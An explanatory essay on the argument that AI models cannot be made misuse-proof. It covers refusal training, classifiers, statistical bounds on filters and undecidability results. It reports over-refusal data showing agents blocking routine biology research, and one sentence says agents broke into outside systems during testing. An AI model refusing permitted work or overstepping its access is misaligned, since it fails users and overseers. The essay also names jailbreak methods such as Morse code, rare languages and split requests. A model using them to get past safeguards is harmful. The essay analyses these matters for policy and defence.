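# Can an AI model be made impossible to misuse? The comparison with general-purpose computers

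## What the claim says and where it comes from

On March 12, 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI safety is not a model property* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They wrote that building an AI model that nobody can misuse is "like trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". Misuse here means a person using a model to cause harm, as opposed to an accident or a model acting on its own.

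Narayanan and Kapoor's leading example is an email. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a message that warns the reader of an urgent deadline and asks her to click on a link. A marketing department could send that message, but a criminal could send the same one for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords and other sensitive data. The harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. They conclude that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

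They were arguing against the assumption that safety is something a model either has or lacks, which they thought most people in AI held without noticing. If that assumption is right, it makes sense for companies to spend heavily on testing models before release, and for policymakers to look for the amount of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous. Policymakers had settled, "rather arbitrarily" in the essay's words, on 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

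### How developers try to prevent misuse

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 experts contributed to, calls a model "general-purpose" if it can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specific function. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through such a model and adjust its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. In post-training, they shape how it responds to people. The model learns to write emails in general, so it can write both marketing emails and phishing emails without anyone programming either as a separate function.

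The oldest safeguard against misuse is refusal training, a part of post-training in which developers teach the model to decline requests they judge harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before GPT-5. The model first learned from worked examples of good responses, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for correctly complying or correctly refusing. Because the decision was binary, the model could decline a legitimate request (over-refusal) or answer one that served a harmful purpose (under-refusal).

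Dual-use requests, whose text is the same whether their purpose is harmless or harmful, are the difficult case. Small changes in phrasing can determine whether a refusal-trained model answers them. Yuan and colleagues twice asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same electrical figures for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like a physics exercise, but refused when the request began with a blunt demand to be told how to light the material.

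OpenAI's replacement, which it calls safe-completion, judges the answer more than the request. Each answer in training gets a safety score *s* between 0 and 1 and a helpfulness score *h* between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A plainly dangerous answer has *s* = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but has a low *h*, so it earns little. The best response to a risky request is therefore to give whatever help the policy allows or to offer a useful alternative. When asked the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 withheld the figures and offered to draft a list of things to ask the supplier. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test built from matched versions of the same task, similarly describes the current aim as full assistance for benign requests, constrained assistance for dual-use ones and refusal for malicious ones. Constrained assistance suits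 questions that have both a general answer and a dangerously detailed one. It is less clear how it would work for the email, since a vaguer version would be of no use to the marketing department.

A safety classifier is a separate AI system, usually smaller than the model it guards, that checks requests or answers and can block them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version. The developers write down categories of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then generates thousands of sample requests and answers in each category, and the developers train the classifiers on these. One classifier reads the request. Another scores the answer as it is generated, estimating after each token (a word or piece of a word) whether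 the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a set threshold, the answer stops midway. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several methods, including writing the request in Morse code, asking in a language rare in the training data, and showing the model a series of invented examples in which it has already complied. Developers collect these attacks and train the model against them. Many current models resist most published methods, but people keep finding new ones.

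How much of this a user can get around depends a good deal on who runs the model. The company behind a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and people use the model through an app or a programming interface. The company can put classifiers in front of the model, watch for suspicious accounts and repair a weakness for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and can't recall them afterwards. A user can run the model without any outside filter and undo its refusal training by training it further on harmful examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year.

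### An earlier version, and what each author wanted

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, published the comparison with computers eight months before Narayanan and Kapoor did in 2024. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) called AI models "general-purpose computing devices" and wrote that guaranteeing their harmlessness would be "like trying to make a computer that can't be misused", for instance to email a blackmail threat. In his acknowledgements, he thanks Narayanan and Kapoor for conversations, so it is hard to say who thought of it first.

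Howard was arguing against *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. He reasoned that if nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose device, a law requiring that guarantee would force developers to keep the model itself from the public and let people use it only through a narrow service such as ChatGPT. Only a few companies, and anyone who stole from them, would then have the full model, and Howard thought this concentration of power was more dangerous than the misuse. He wanted governments to regulate how models are used rather than how they are developed. People who did harm with a tool would be liable for it, operators would have to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and society would harden the places where an attack could do the most damage.

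Howard made the same case in April 2024 against SB-1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of large models. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) compared a model to a word processor, a calculator and a web browser, and warned that if the makers of such tools were liable for misuse, only big companies with large legal teams could make them. That June, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) recommended that lawmakers legislate for systems (a model together with the product around it) instead of models. Howard later added that, according to a California legislative committee, the bill's original definitions had been meant for systems.

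Narayanan and Kapoor were less concerned with licences than with where safety work goes. They made four recommendations:

- Put the main defences against misuse outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing these are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.
- Judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow.
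- Stop using red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm) to find out whether a model can be misused, since "the answer is always yes", and use it as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.
- Let outside parties lead that red teaming. A developer who discovered that its model could run a hacking campaign would have no fix to apply, and would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

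They took the same position a year later in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that advocates resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks.

The two versions differ over whether a company's restricted service could prevent misuse. Howard thinks it is the only arrangement that could rule misuse out, but he objects to its consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor's email example suggests that even this service couldn't do so, because a criminal can get that email from a closely supervised chatbot as easily as from a downloaded model. They also disagree with Howard about the developer's responsibility. Howard generally wouldn't hold the toolmaker responsible unless it had been negligent. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful use, and they would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed,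 to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

### The limits the essay sets itself

*AI safety is not a model property* is about misuse that breaks no safeguard, where even a perfectly behaved model would grant the request. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this more fundamental than jailbreaks, which they set aside as "potentially fixable". It includes misuse without malice, such as a student having a chatbot do her homework. Accidents, bias and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model will process) are different problems, and they think their argument applies "less strongly" to many of these.

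The line between jailbreaks and other misuse is not perfectly sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes it as a jailbreak when a user breaks a harmful task into innocuous pieces and asks for each in a separate conversation. Yet a well-behaved model might properly answer each request taken alone, so this method looks very much like the misuse that the essay is about. Much of the later evidence is similarly hard to classify.

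Narayanan and Kapoor also name exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model can refuse to produce it without knowing the user's purpose, and they say it is important to train models to refuse such requests. Another exception is copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented. It can refuse those images only by refusing all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor still think this blanket refusal is worthwhile, unlike a refusal to write any emails, so their case for refusing depends on how much innocent users lose by it.

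Narayanan and Kapoor add that their point "is not that red teaming or aligning models is useless" (aligning a model means training it to behave as its developers intend). In an earlier essay with the philosopher Seth Lazar, *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, they credited alignment with making chatbots fit for public use, since earlier models tended to produce offensive text unprompted. They also thought it useful against casual wrongdoers, such as a teenager who wants to bully a classmate. They called it pointless against people "who can write code or have even a small budget", because such people can pay someone to strip the training out of an open model. Their analysis did not cover filters that use a separate model, like the classifiers described above.

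### Three readings of one sentence

People who quote the comparison with computers may have any of three claims in mind:

(a) Nobody can make a general-purpose model misuse-proof.

(b) Usefulness and resistance to misuse trade off, so that a developer who wants more of one must accept less of the other.

(c) Defences inside the model are of little value.

Claim (a) is about what is possible, and it is meaningful only for general-purpose models, meaning those that do a wide range of work. A model that declined every request would be impossible to misuse but also useless. A single request that a general-purpose model has to grant, and that also helps a criminal, is enough to show that the model can be misused. Showing that every possible general-purpose model can be misused takes an argument or a proof, which refusal rates from today's products can't provide.

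Claim (b) is quantitative, so testing it means tightening a model's safeguards and measuring how the numbers of over-refusals and under-refusals change. The results may well differ by subject. Preventing misuse could require refusing a great many legitimate requests about emails but few about nerve agents, in which case a single figure for "the trade-off" would mislead.

Claim (c) is about harm in the world. Whether it is true depends on who misuses models, how many of them a refusal stops, what those people do next, and how well an email filter or a software patch would have done the same job. It doesn't follow from (a), since a defence that sometimes fails can still prevent a great deal of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the blunt form of (c), but their title and a closing line that "no amount of 'guardrails' will close this gap" make it easy to think they hold it. At least one early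 critic seems to have read them that way. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that "it sometimes makes sense to perform safety interventions at the model level", which Narayanan and Kapoor had already granted in their exceptions.

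## The argument from missing context, and the objections to it

Narayanan and Kapoor make their case mostly through examples. The examples share an argument about information, which has four premises:

1. Whether an answer does harm depends on what somebody does with it.
2. A model receives the request and whatever else the user chooses to include. It doesn't receive the rest of the user's plan.
3. Some harmful requests have exactly the same wording as harmless ones.
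4. A refusal rule works only from what the model receives, so it must treat identical requests identically.

A refusal rule here means anything that decides whether to answer or refuse a request, whether it comes from refusal training, a safety classifier or both. When criminals and legitimate users word a request the same way, the rule has to either answer the criminals or refuse the legitimate users. Choosing at random produces some of both mistakes. OpenAI's safe-completion training adds the option of a partial answer, but both groups still get the same partial answer.

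So no rule can avoid both kinds of error. *AI safety is not a model property* makes the slightly stronger prediction that relying on alignment will produce both false positives and false negatives. This prediction needs another assumption, because a developer who answers every request that legitimate and malicious users word the same way blocks no legitimate users, and one who refuses all such requests misses no misuse. Real developers answer some of these requests and refuse others, and they make both errors.

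Most of the weight rests on premise 3, which is truer of some subjects than of others.

### Phishing, pathogens, news and intimate images

The premise holds almost completely for phishing. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) made the same point in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* a year before Narayanan and Kapoor, writing that it would be hard to tell a spear-phishing text (one tailored to a single victim) from a marketing email, and that blocking such texts could noticeably interfere with legitimate use. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor extended the example to a whole attack. The attacker scans social media profiles, picks out people who have posted personal details, writes each of them a message and uses the passwords they send back. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these tasks is malicious in itself. The harm comes from how the attacker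 combines them, which only the attacker's own code shows.

Their second case is a terrorist who wants to make a pathogen. They think the information is easy to find online and that the hard parts are getting raw materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. A model could help with those too, but most of the questions would be about synthetic biology in general. To be sure the model couldn't help, its developer would have to make it refuse all bioengineering questions. But some of the terrorist's questions would be specific, and a developer can refuse those without shutting out every biologist. That wouldn't make the model impossible to misuse, but it might make it less useful to the terrorist.

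The third case is disinformation. Even if a model refused every request for a false statement, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts did more damage than false ones. The problem is harder here than with phishing. A phishing page may already exist when the criminal asks for the email, so a model with access to his files could in principle find it, but the propagandist may not decide how to frame the summary until after he has read it.

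The four premises also apply to intimate images made without the subject's consent, yet Narayanan and Kapoor accept a blanket refusal there. Their corrected footnote attributes the difference from emails to the "relative cost of false positives and false negatives". The argument from missing context therefore shows that errors will occur, but not which requests a developer should refuse. To decide that, the developer still has to ask how many errors are unavoidable and how serious each one is.

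### How well any refusal rule can do

Statistics has an exact answer to the first of these. Take all the harmful requests a model receives and all the harmless ones, and treat each group as a probability distribution over possible texts. Call the harmful distribution *M* and the harmless one *L*. For any set *A* of texts, *M*(*A*) is the share of harmful requests that fall in the set, and *L*(*A*) is the share of harmless ones. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest gap that any set can produce:

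$$\mathrm{TV}(M,L)=\max_A\,|M(A)-L(A)|=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |M(x)-L(x)|$$

It is 0 when the two groups send the same texts in the same proportions, and 1 when they have no text in common. For every refusal rule,

$$\text{share of harmful requests refused}-\text{share of harmless requests refused}\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(M,L)$$

The proof starts from the set of texts that a rule refuses. The left-hand side is the gap that this set produces, and the distance on the right is by definition the largest gap that any set can produce. A rule that sometimes decides at random is an average of rules that don't, so its gap can't exceed that maximum either.

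People apply this standard result to many kinds of detectors. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies it to software that tries to tell students' writing from a chatbot's, and *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies it to monitors that watch AI agents for failures.

An example with invented numbers shows what this means for emails. Suppose that 10% of criminals ask bluntly for a message that will steal passwords, and the other 90% write just what a marketing department would write. Suppose also that 0.1% of legitimate users, perhaps people who run security training, send the blunt version. A developer who refuses only the blunt requests stops 10% of the criminals and 0.1% of legitimate users. The distance is therefore 0.099, and no rule can achieve a wider gap. To stop 95% of the criminals, the developer would also have to refuse ordinary-looking requests at random,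 and would end up refusing about 94% of legitimate users, which is a numerical version of Narayanan and Kapoor's "refuse to generate emails".

The bound holds however intelligent the detector is. A human copywriter who received the same email brief, with nothing else to go on, couldn't tell whether it came from a criminal, so human-level understanding wouldn't let a model tell either. A more intelligent model can make better use of the clues in a request, and may find some that a person would miss, but it can't find clues that aren't there. The bound also doesn't depend on how much computing a filter would need, which matters a lot in other mathematical results about filters.

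Nobody knows the distance for real requests, and it changes because criminals choose their own wording. Once they learn that blunt requests fail, they can copy the marketing department's wording, and the distance shrinks. A filter that performs well on last year's attacks may therefore have a harder task this year, even if nobody has found a technical flaw in it.

The distance can also grow if the monitor receives more information. *Blind to What They Can Fix* notes that the bound covers everything the monitor receives, so the bound changes when the monitor receives more. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a similar idea in a footnote about forensics, by which they mean reviewing accounts after the fact. A reviewer can look at hundreds of requests from one account together, and if an attack has already happened, such as a disinformation campaign that used a model's text, can treat it as evidence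 of intent. They consider this far easier than building safety into the model. Premise 2 is about the information a model has at the moment of the request, and the company that runs the model may later have much more.

### What each mistake costs

Let *B* be the cost of refusing a legitimate user and *H* the cost of helping a harmful one, in the same units. Let *P* be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the model has received. Answering has an expected cost of *P* × *H*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × *B*. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

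$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{request})>\frac{B}{B+H}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one request in a thousand with a certain wording is harmful, so *P* = 0.001, and that *B* = 1. If *H* = 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.0099. *P* is well below that, so the developer should answer, because answering does 0.1 units of harm on average and refusing loses 0.999 units of benefit. If *H* = 100,000, the threshold drops to about 0.00001 and the developer should refuse, because answering now does 100 units of harm on average. The decision changes at *H* = 999. The model has the same information in both cases, and 999 out of every 1,000 people it turns away in the second are innocent.

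This explains why Narayanan and Kapoor judge emails and intimate images differently. It also shows why premises 1 to 4 don't imply that refusals are pointless, since a developer can know almost nothing about a user's purpose and still be right to refuse.

*H* and *B* are both easy to misjudge. *H* should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent, so it is smaller if the user can get the same help elsewhere. *B* can be much more than irritation. *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research* is a vaccine researcher's account of asking chatbots how the genetic diversity of Lassa virus strains in Nigeria should guide the choice of viral sequences to study. ChatGPT and Claude limited their answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, answered and went on to help design parts of the vaccine. This is one person's experience, but in this case the refusals got in the way of vaccine research and the information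 was available anyway.

Rare misuse makes things worse for innocent users, even with an accurate filter. Imagine a million requests of which 0.1% are harmful, and a filter that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 19,980 |
| Answered | 50 | 979,020 |

The filter blocks about 21 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. It is still worth having if *H* is more than about 21 times *B*, because it prevents 950 × *H* units of harm and causes 19,980 × *B*. With *H* = 100 and *B* = 1, it prevents 95,000 units of harm and causes 19,980.

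This result differs from the earlier example, where the developer should have answered at *H* = 100, because the filter provides some information. Among the requests it flags, the probability of harm is about 0.045, which is above the threshold, instead of 0.001. The filter can raise that probability only because the harmful and harmless requests differ. A gap of 93 percentage points between the two blocking rates requires a total variation distance of at least 0.93, so nobody could build this filter for the emails in the earlier example.

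At *H* = 100,000, the requests that pass the filter still include 50 harmful ones, so their probability of harm is about 0.00005. That is five times the threshold, so the developer should refuse all million requests, including those that passed the filter. Refusing everything would be absurd for a general chatbot, but it might be sensible for a narrow subject such as nerve agents.

Anderljung and Hazell, who were both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had a name for the problem: the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses, they wrote, also hinders good ones. They proposed judging a restriction by multiplying a Value Ratio and a Targetedness Ratio:

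$$\text{Value Ratio}=\frac{\text{number of misuses}}{\text{number of uses}}\times\frac{\text{average harm of a misuse}}{\text{average value of a use}}$$

$$\text{Targetedness Ratio}=\frac{\text{share of misuses caught}}{\text{share of uses caught}}\times\frac{\text{average effect on misuses}}{\text{average effect on uses}}$$

The product of these is the harm that a restriction prevents divided by the benefit it destroys, so a restriction is worth having when the product is above 1. For the filter above, with *H* = 100, the product is about 4.8 if a block completely stops whatever it blocks. (In the text they define targetedness with the fraction inverted, but the product only makes sense with the version in the equation.)

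This adds the last fraction in the equation to the threshold rule. A criminal whose request fails may reword it or go to another model, while a legitimate user may simply give up. If a block prevents only a fifth of the harm in the requests it catches but destroys all the value of the harmless ones, the product falls from 4.8 to 0.95, and the filter does slightly more harm than good even though it is as accurate as before.

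Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this sort of arithmetic, at least for catastrophes. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that a car insurer has records of past accidents and a poker player has an exact model of the game, while people who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have neither. The estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody can reliably quantify the benefits that a restriction would forgo. They were discussing government policy, but refusals face the same difficulty. A company could roughly estimate how many email requests come from criminals by looking at the accounts it later bans. For bioterrorism, the decision depends on the product of *P* and *H*, and both are mostly guesses.

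This is a good reason to distrust any precise threshold, but a developer still has to choose one, because a model has to either answer a request or not. The rule can make the assumptions behind that choice explicit. A developer who lets a model answer a type of request that is harmful once in a thousand times is assuming that *H* is less than 999 times *B*, and other people can argue about whether that is plausible.

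### A safeguard doesn't have to be perfect

The argument from missing context rules out a perfect refusal rule. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (May 2024), Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, objected to concluding too much from this. He argued that it takes skill to decide whether a safety measure belongs in the model, in the surrounding system or in the place where people use it, and he thought blanket statements that exclude any of these were unhelpful.

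Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is a plan built on that view. It aims for a documented argument that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low", a much weaker goal than making misuse impossible. Google DeepMind would train the model to refuse harmful requests, limit dangerous capabilities to vetted users, and use AI to strengthen society's defences so that causing severe harm stays difficult even with a model's help.

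O'Keefe is clearly right on the general point, and the threshold rule shows why. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly grant it, but they sometimes write as if safeguards inside the model did nothing against misuse. In their 2025 essay, they write that model-level measures against phishing "would be ineffective" and that the brittleness of refusal training is inherent and probably unfixable, although a year earlier they had set jailbreaks aside as potentially fixable. They conflate two failures in the 2025 essay. Missing context is inherent in the sense that premises 1 to 4 establish. Someone who gets past a refusal by rewriting the request in Morse code is exploiting a separate weakness, and nothing in those premises implies that it will last.

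Distinguishing jailbreaks from missing context also helps to show what additional layers of defence can achieve. If refusal training misses one harmful request in ten, and a classifier independently misses one in ten, the two together miss one in a hundred. It is reasonable to hope for such independence with jailbreaks, because an odd encoding that fools the model may not fool the classifier. But with the phishing email, both systems read the same innocent text, so the classifier has no extra information that would help it catch what the model missed.

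*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for hard limits on what models can do, recommends combining controls on the training data, the weights and the deployed system, because each fails in its own way when used alone. It still lists the dual-use nature of knowledge among the open challenges. An email scanner that checks where a link leads is a more useful second layer against phishing than another classifier, because it uses information that the model lacked. O'Keefe's objection is therefore a reason for a developer to keep the safeguards inside the model, but not much reason to expect that adding more there will solve the dual-use problem.

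### Cars, medicines and drones

People misuse cars, planes and medicines too, and governments still regulate how safe these products are. The fact that someone can misuse a model therefore doesn't seem enough to show that safety isn't a property of the model.

The safety rules for such products mostly deal with accidents. Brakes protect a driver who means no harm and the people around her, but nobody expects a car's design to stop a bank robber from driving away. Societies deal with deliberate misuse mainly by checking on people, through driving licences, prescriptions and the police. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about misuse, so the comparison with cars does little to rebut their argument, though it is a good answer to their essay's broader title.

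Drones are a better example for the objector. Anderljung and Hazell mention that commercial drones come with "geofences", preset boundaries that make the drone issue a warning and hover when it reaches them. Geofences restrict misuse from inside the product without requiring anyone to know what the pilot intends. They work because a drone has a record of its own position, which largely determines whether it should be flying there. We can similarly ask, for each kind of request a model receives, whether the model has the fact that separates harmful use from harmless use. The text of a bomb recipe comes close to being that fact, but in the email example the fact is on a separate web page.

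### Few legitimate users and extreme harm

The email example is about as favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor as possible, because nearly everybody needs emails and one phishing message does limited damage. On some other subjects, hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask and the worst outcome is mass death. In those cases *B* is small in total and *H* is enormous, so the threshold rule favours refusing almost every request.

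Anderljung and Hazell thought so too, even though they generally preferred to intervene later in the process. Someone who intervenes after a model has produced its output can find out what the user did with it, so later measures tend to be better targeted. They considered restrictions on capabilities justified where later measures aren't effective enough, where the harm is very large, or where the restriction barely affects legitimate use. Their example of the first condition is nuclear weapons, which states try to stop others from getting because it is hard to defend against them afterward.

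Anderljung and Hazell's main AI example is a 2021 experiment in which two researchers reversed the scoring of a drug-discovery model that normally penalises toxicity. In a few hours on a 2015 laptop, the model listed over 40,000 toxins and predicted that some would be deadlier than known chemical warfare agents. Anderljung and Hazell suggested letting people use such models only through the developer's own interface, with a filter that withholds compounds above a certain toxicity and an approval process for researchers who need them. The filter would depend on the compound rather than on what the user says, so it would avoid much of the missing-context problem. The two researchers had used public data and software, so a determined person could build the same thing, but Anderljung and Hazell argue that reducing the number of people who can is still worthwhile.

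Developers have focused on this area. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers only severe, large-scale catastrophic misuse in its account of biological safeguards, such as creating and deploying a bioweapon.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply with their pathogen case. A terrorist doesn't need to ask for a complete bioweapon plan, which may have very few legitimate users. He can ask hundreds of ordinary questions about growing cells, which many people have legitimate reasons to ask. A developer who wants to block his questions must either block legitimate users too or find a way to distinguish him from them.

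One test suggests that developers were not distinguishing legitimate biology research from threats very well. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, AI agents based on various models received both routine research tasks and constructed threats. Depending on the model and the software around it, they refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the threats. When LatchBio asked them directly to do the work, they refused legitimate research *more* often than threats. Refusing requests at random would have done better, since the two rates would have been equal. Most of the refusals came from the companies' filters rather than the models themselves, and GPT-5.5's filter alone stopped 40% of the routine tasks. LatchBio, a company, wrote the threats itself, so the result depends on how closely they resemble real ones. The test does show that what counts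 as a subject with few legitimate users depends on where someone draws the line, and that the restricted side can include ordinary biology.

The objection therefore succeeds for a fairly narrow set of requests and weakens as that set grows. Within the set, a developer can refuse nearly every request and do much more good than harm, which is enough to refute the view that defences inside the model have little value. The argument from missing context can't settle whether a terrorist could manage without answers to those requests, because that depends on facts about biology and terrorists.

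### Agents that carry out the whole task

An AI agent can carry out a task of many steps using a browser and other software, whereas in 2024 it was natural to picture a chatbot that wrote one email and received no information about what happened next. If a criminal asks an agent to research the victims, write the messages, build the web page and collect the passwords, the agent's instructions contain the combination of steps that Narayanan and Kapoor located in the attacker's own code, so premise 2 is false for that request.

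An attacker can respond by dividing the work. He builds the web page himself, or has another model build it, and asks the agent only for the email. This hides the context from the agent again, but he loses some of the automation that made the agent attractive. That loss may be trivial for a skilled criminal with his own software, but it could stop a beginner who needed the agent because he couldn't do the steps himself.

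A criminal can also lie about his purpose. If an agent asks why it should break into a network, he can say that the owner hired him to test its security, which is a normal thing for an owner to do. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) raises this objection to every system that infers a user's purpose from the request or the chat history, since users supply that material and can easily fabricate it. The paper proposes verifying who the user is. In terms of the bound, extra context widens the distance between harmful and harmless requests only if it is hard to fake. Claiming permission takes no effort, so it doesn't help distinguish criminals from legitimate users. Scale Labs even observed the most refusals when defenders combined such a claim with vocabulary that sounded like an attack. Creating a convincing fake company, with its own documents and a history of ordinary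 work, takes considerably more effort.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor considered a related proposal to give the model much more personal information about its user. They agreed that this would make it easier to judge her intentions, but thought it would reduce safety overall, because it breaks the security principle of least privilege (giving each part of a system only the access it needs) and creates a store of personal data that attackers could steal. This is a strong objection to giving a chatbot access to a user's private files just to judge her. It is a weaker objection for agents, whose users already give them access to files and accounts to get work done. An agent can take that material into account without asking for more.

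This objection weakens the argument's premises more than the others do, and it will probably weaken them further as people hand over longer tasks. But it doesn't show that a model can be made impossible to misuse, because a general-purpose agent will still write a single email when asked, and that is enough for misuse.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn the argument. *The newsletter at a glance*, an index of their writing, still listed the 2024 essay among their foundational ones in August 2026. But they now also rely on other arguments. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, they wrote that their position on misuse depends on the balance between attackers and defenders and on society's ability to build resilience. They accepted that restricting access to advanced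 systems "might be helpful in the short run", but said that open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones.

Downloadable models are a different reason to doubt safeguards inside a model. Even a closed model that knew its users' intentions would be of limited help if criminals could download a nearly equal one a few months later. This reason is weaker than the argument from missing context in one respect, because it depends on how long the delay is and whether defenders use that time. The argument from missing context would hold even if there were only one model in the world.

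In September 2026, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems during testing, Narayanan and Kapoor described what they had got wrong. They had paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing models, rather than releasing them. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly models could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. The first two admissions are about AI systems acting without a malicious user, so they don't affect the claim about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor still said that aligning a model doesn't help against malicious users. The third affects the claim indirectly. It doesn't give a model any more information about who is asking, but if models are better at hacking than they had expected, *H* is higher for requests about hacking, and a developer should refuse those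 requests at a lower probability of harm than their earlier view suggested.

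## What mathematical results prove about filtering

The distance bound limits a filter that lacks the fact it needs. Computer scientists have also proved limits on filters that have the whole text but still can't determine what the text will do. Some of them describe perfect filtering as impossible, but their proofs don't show that nobody can prevent misuse. How much a developer should worry depends largely on the proofs' assumptions.

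### Rice's theorem

The oldest of these results is about computer programs, so it is the closest thing to a proof behind Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison. Henry Gordon Rice proved it in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it has such a property. Logicians call such a question undecidable.

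No scanner can correctly predict, for every program, whether running it will delete the user's files. A small program could search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and delete the files if it finds one. To be right about this program, a scanner would have to be right about Goldbach's conjecture, a claim from 1742 that no such number exists, which mathematicians have failed to prove for centuries. We could replace the search with any other harmless computation, and the program would delete the files exactly when that computation finished. A scanner that was right about every program could therefore predict whether any given computation will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

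An antivirus scanner can still recognise and block thousands of known harmful programs. It can also block every program it can't prove harmless, which lets nothing harmful through but stops a lot of useful software. Rice's theorem only rules out a scanner that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one.

A computer can also block harmful actions without predicting what a program will do. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it observes every action of a running program and can stop each one. For example, the monitor can let a program run and block any attempt to delete a file. But somebody has to list the harmful actions beforehand. If a program does only ordinary things, such as writing a file, and the harm lies in what it writes, the monitor has to judge the text.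 Sending an email is also an ordinary action, so a monitor wouldn't solve the phishing problem.

### Judging a text by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to language models. It defines censorship as a function that passes a text if it is permissible and otherwise replaces it with something permissible, such as an apology. Syntactic censorship looks for particular words or patterns, while semantic censorship judges what the text means, for example whether it explains how to commit a crime. Models can write programs, and no filter can always decide correctly whether to permit a program based on what it does.

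Amer and colleagues give a more general version. If a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the developer's policy. If no algorithm can, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks all the forbidden ones must also block infinitely many permitted ones. An algorithm can check a text for banned phrases, but none can decide whether any given statement of arithmetic is false. Nor can any algorithm decide whether a message would lead an idealised recipient to do harm. That recipient carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No human reader does this, so Amer and colleagues note that the result isn't a theorem about persuasion.

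Real models also have limits on the length of their answers, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem doesn't technically apply to real computers. Only finitely many texts fit within a given limit, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect filter. Such a list exists for every limit, but if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can produce the correct list for every limit.

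Finite limits on an AI agent don't necessarily make its safety easy to check. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) studies agents that write and run programs. Without limits, no guardrail can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one while letting all other programs run. A list of approved tools doesn't help if one of the tools is an interpreter, which runs whatever code the agent gives it. With limits on the agent's memory, the values it handles and its running time, an algorithm can decide whether the agent is safe, but the problem is PSPACE-complete. Roughly, this means every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

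*LLM Censorship* has a second theorem that does cover answers of limited length. It has three main assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes, such as a cipher, to its own answer.
- A disguised version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can undo the disguise.
- The filter reads only the answer and has no information about which disguises the recipient can undo.

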